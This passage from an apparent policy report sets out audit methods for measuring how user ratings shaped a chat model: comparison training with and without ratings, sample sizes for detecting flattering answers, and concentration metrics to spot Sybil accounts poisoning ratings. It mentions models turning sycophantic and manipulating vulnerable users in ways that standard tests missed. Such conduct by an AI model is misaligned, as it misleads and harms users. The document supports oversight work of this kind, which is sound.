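The auditor can run this test without reading anyone's conversation. The team that holds the key to the pseudonyms can look up each rater's opt-out history and give the auditor only the setting on the relevant date. The auditor can check the team's answers with a few test accounts.

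### Training with and without ratings

A company can measure how ratings changed a model by training two versions from the same checkpoint, one of them with the weight on predicted thumbs set to zero. If it also used ratings to choose training examples, it has to choose that version's examples another way. Han and colleagues used much the same design in their experiment with heart reactions at Meta, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison for the GPT-4o update.

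The auditor needs a fairly large set of prompts. If 10% of one model's answers are flattering and 12% of the other's are, the auditor would need about 3,800 scored answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training also involves some randomness, so two models can differ by chance, and the company may need to train each version several times.

Audit prompts should resemble the conversations the company trained on and include some from vulnerable users. Otherwise auditors could miss targeted manipulation, as standard tests did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

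Companies will object to the expense of training another model for comparison. They could limit it by repeating only the last stage of training, or by running the comparison on a smaller model first. The Commission's July regulation gives it access to existing models, but doesn't clearly let it order a company to train another one. For now, an auditor would probably need the company's cooperation.

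### Measuring the most active accounts

Suppose 100,000 accounts each supply 5 ratings and another 1,000 accounts each supply 500. Both groups contribute half a million ratings, so about 1% of accounts supply half the total. The auditor can also calculate an effective number of raters, where w is the total weight of each account's ratings:

effective raters = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If each rating has a weight of 1, the effective number of accounts is about 3,960. This means the ratings from 101,000 accounts are as concentrated as if 3,960 accounts had each given the same number. Capping each account at 5 ratings would raise the effective number to 101,000.

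A fail justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack, because the most active raters may just be enthusiastic. A pass doesn't rule out a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many accounts, so the auditor should repeat the calculation after grouping accounts that share a payment card or phone number. The auditor should also repeat it for individual subjects, such as a rare illness.

Counting ratings doesn't show how much they changed the model. To measure that, the company could train another version without ratings from its most active 1% of accounts and compare the two models' answers. If the answers hardly differed, those accounts probably had little influence on the behaviours tested.
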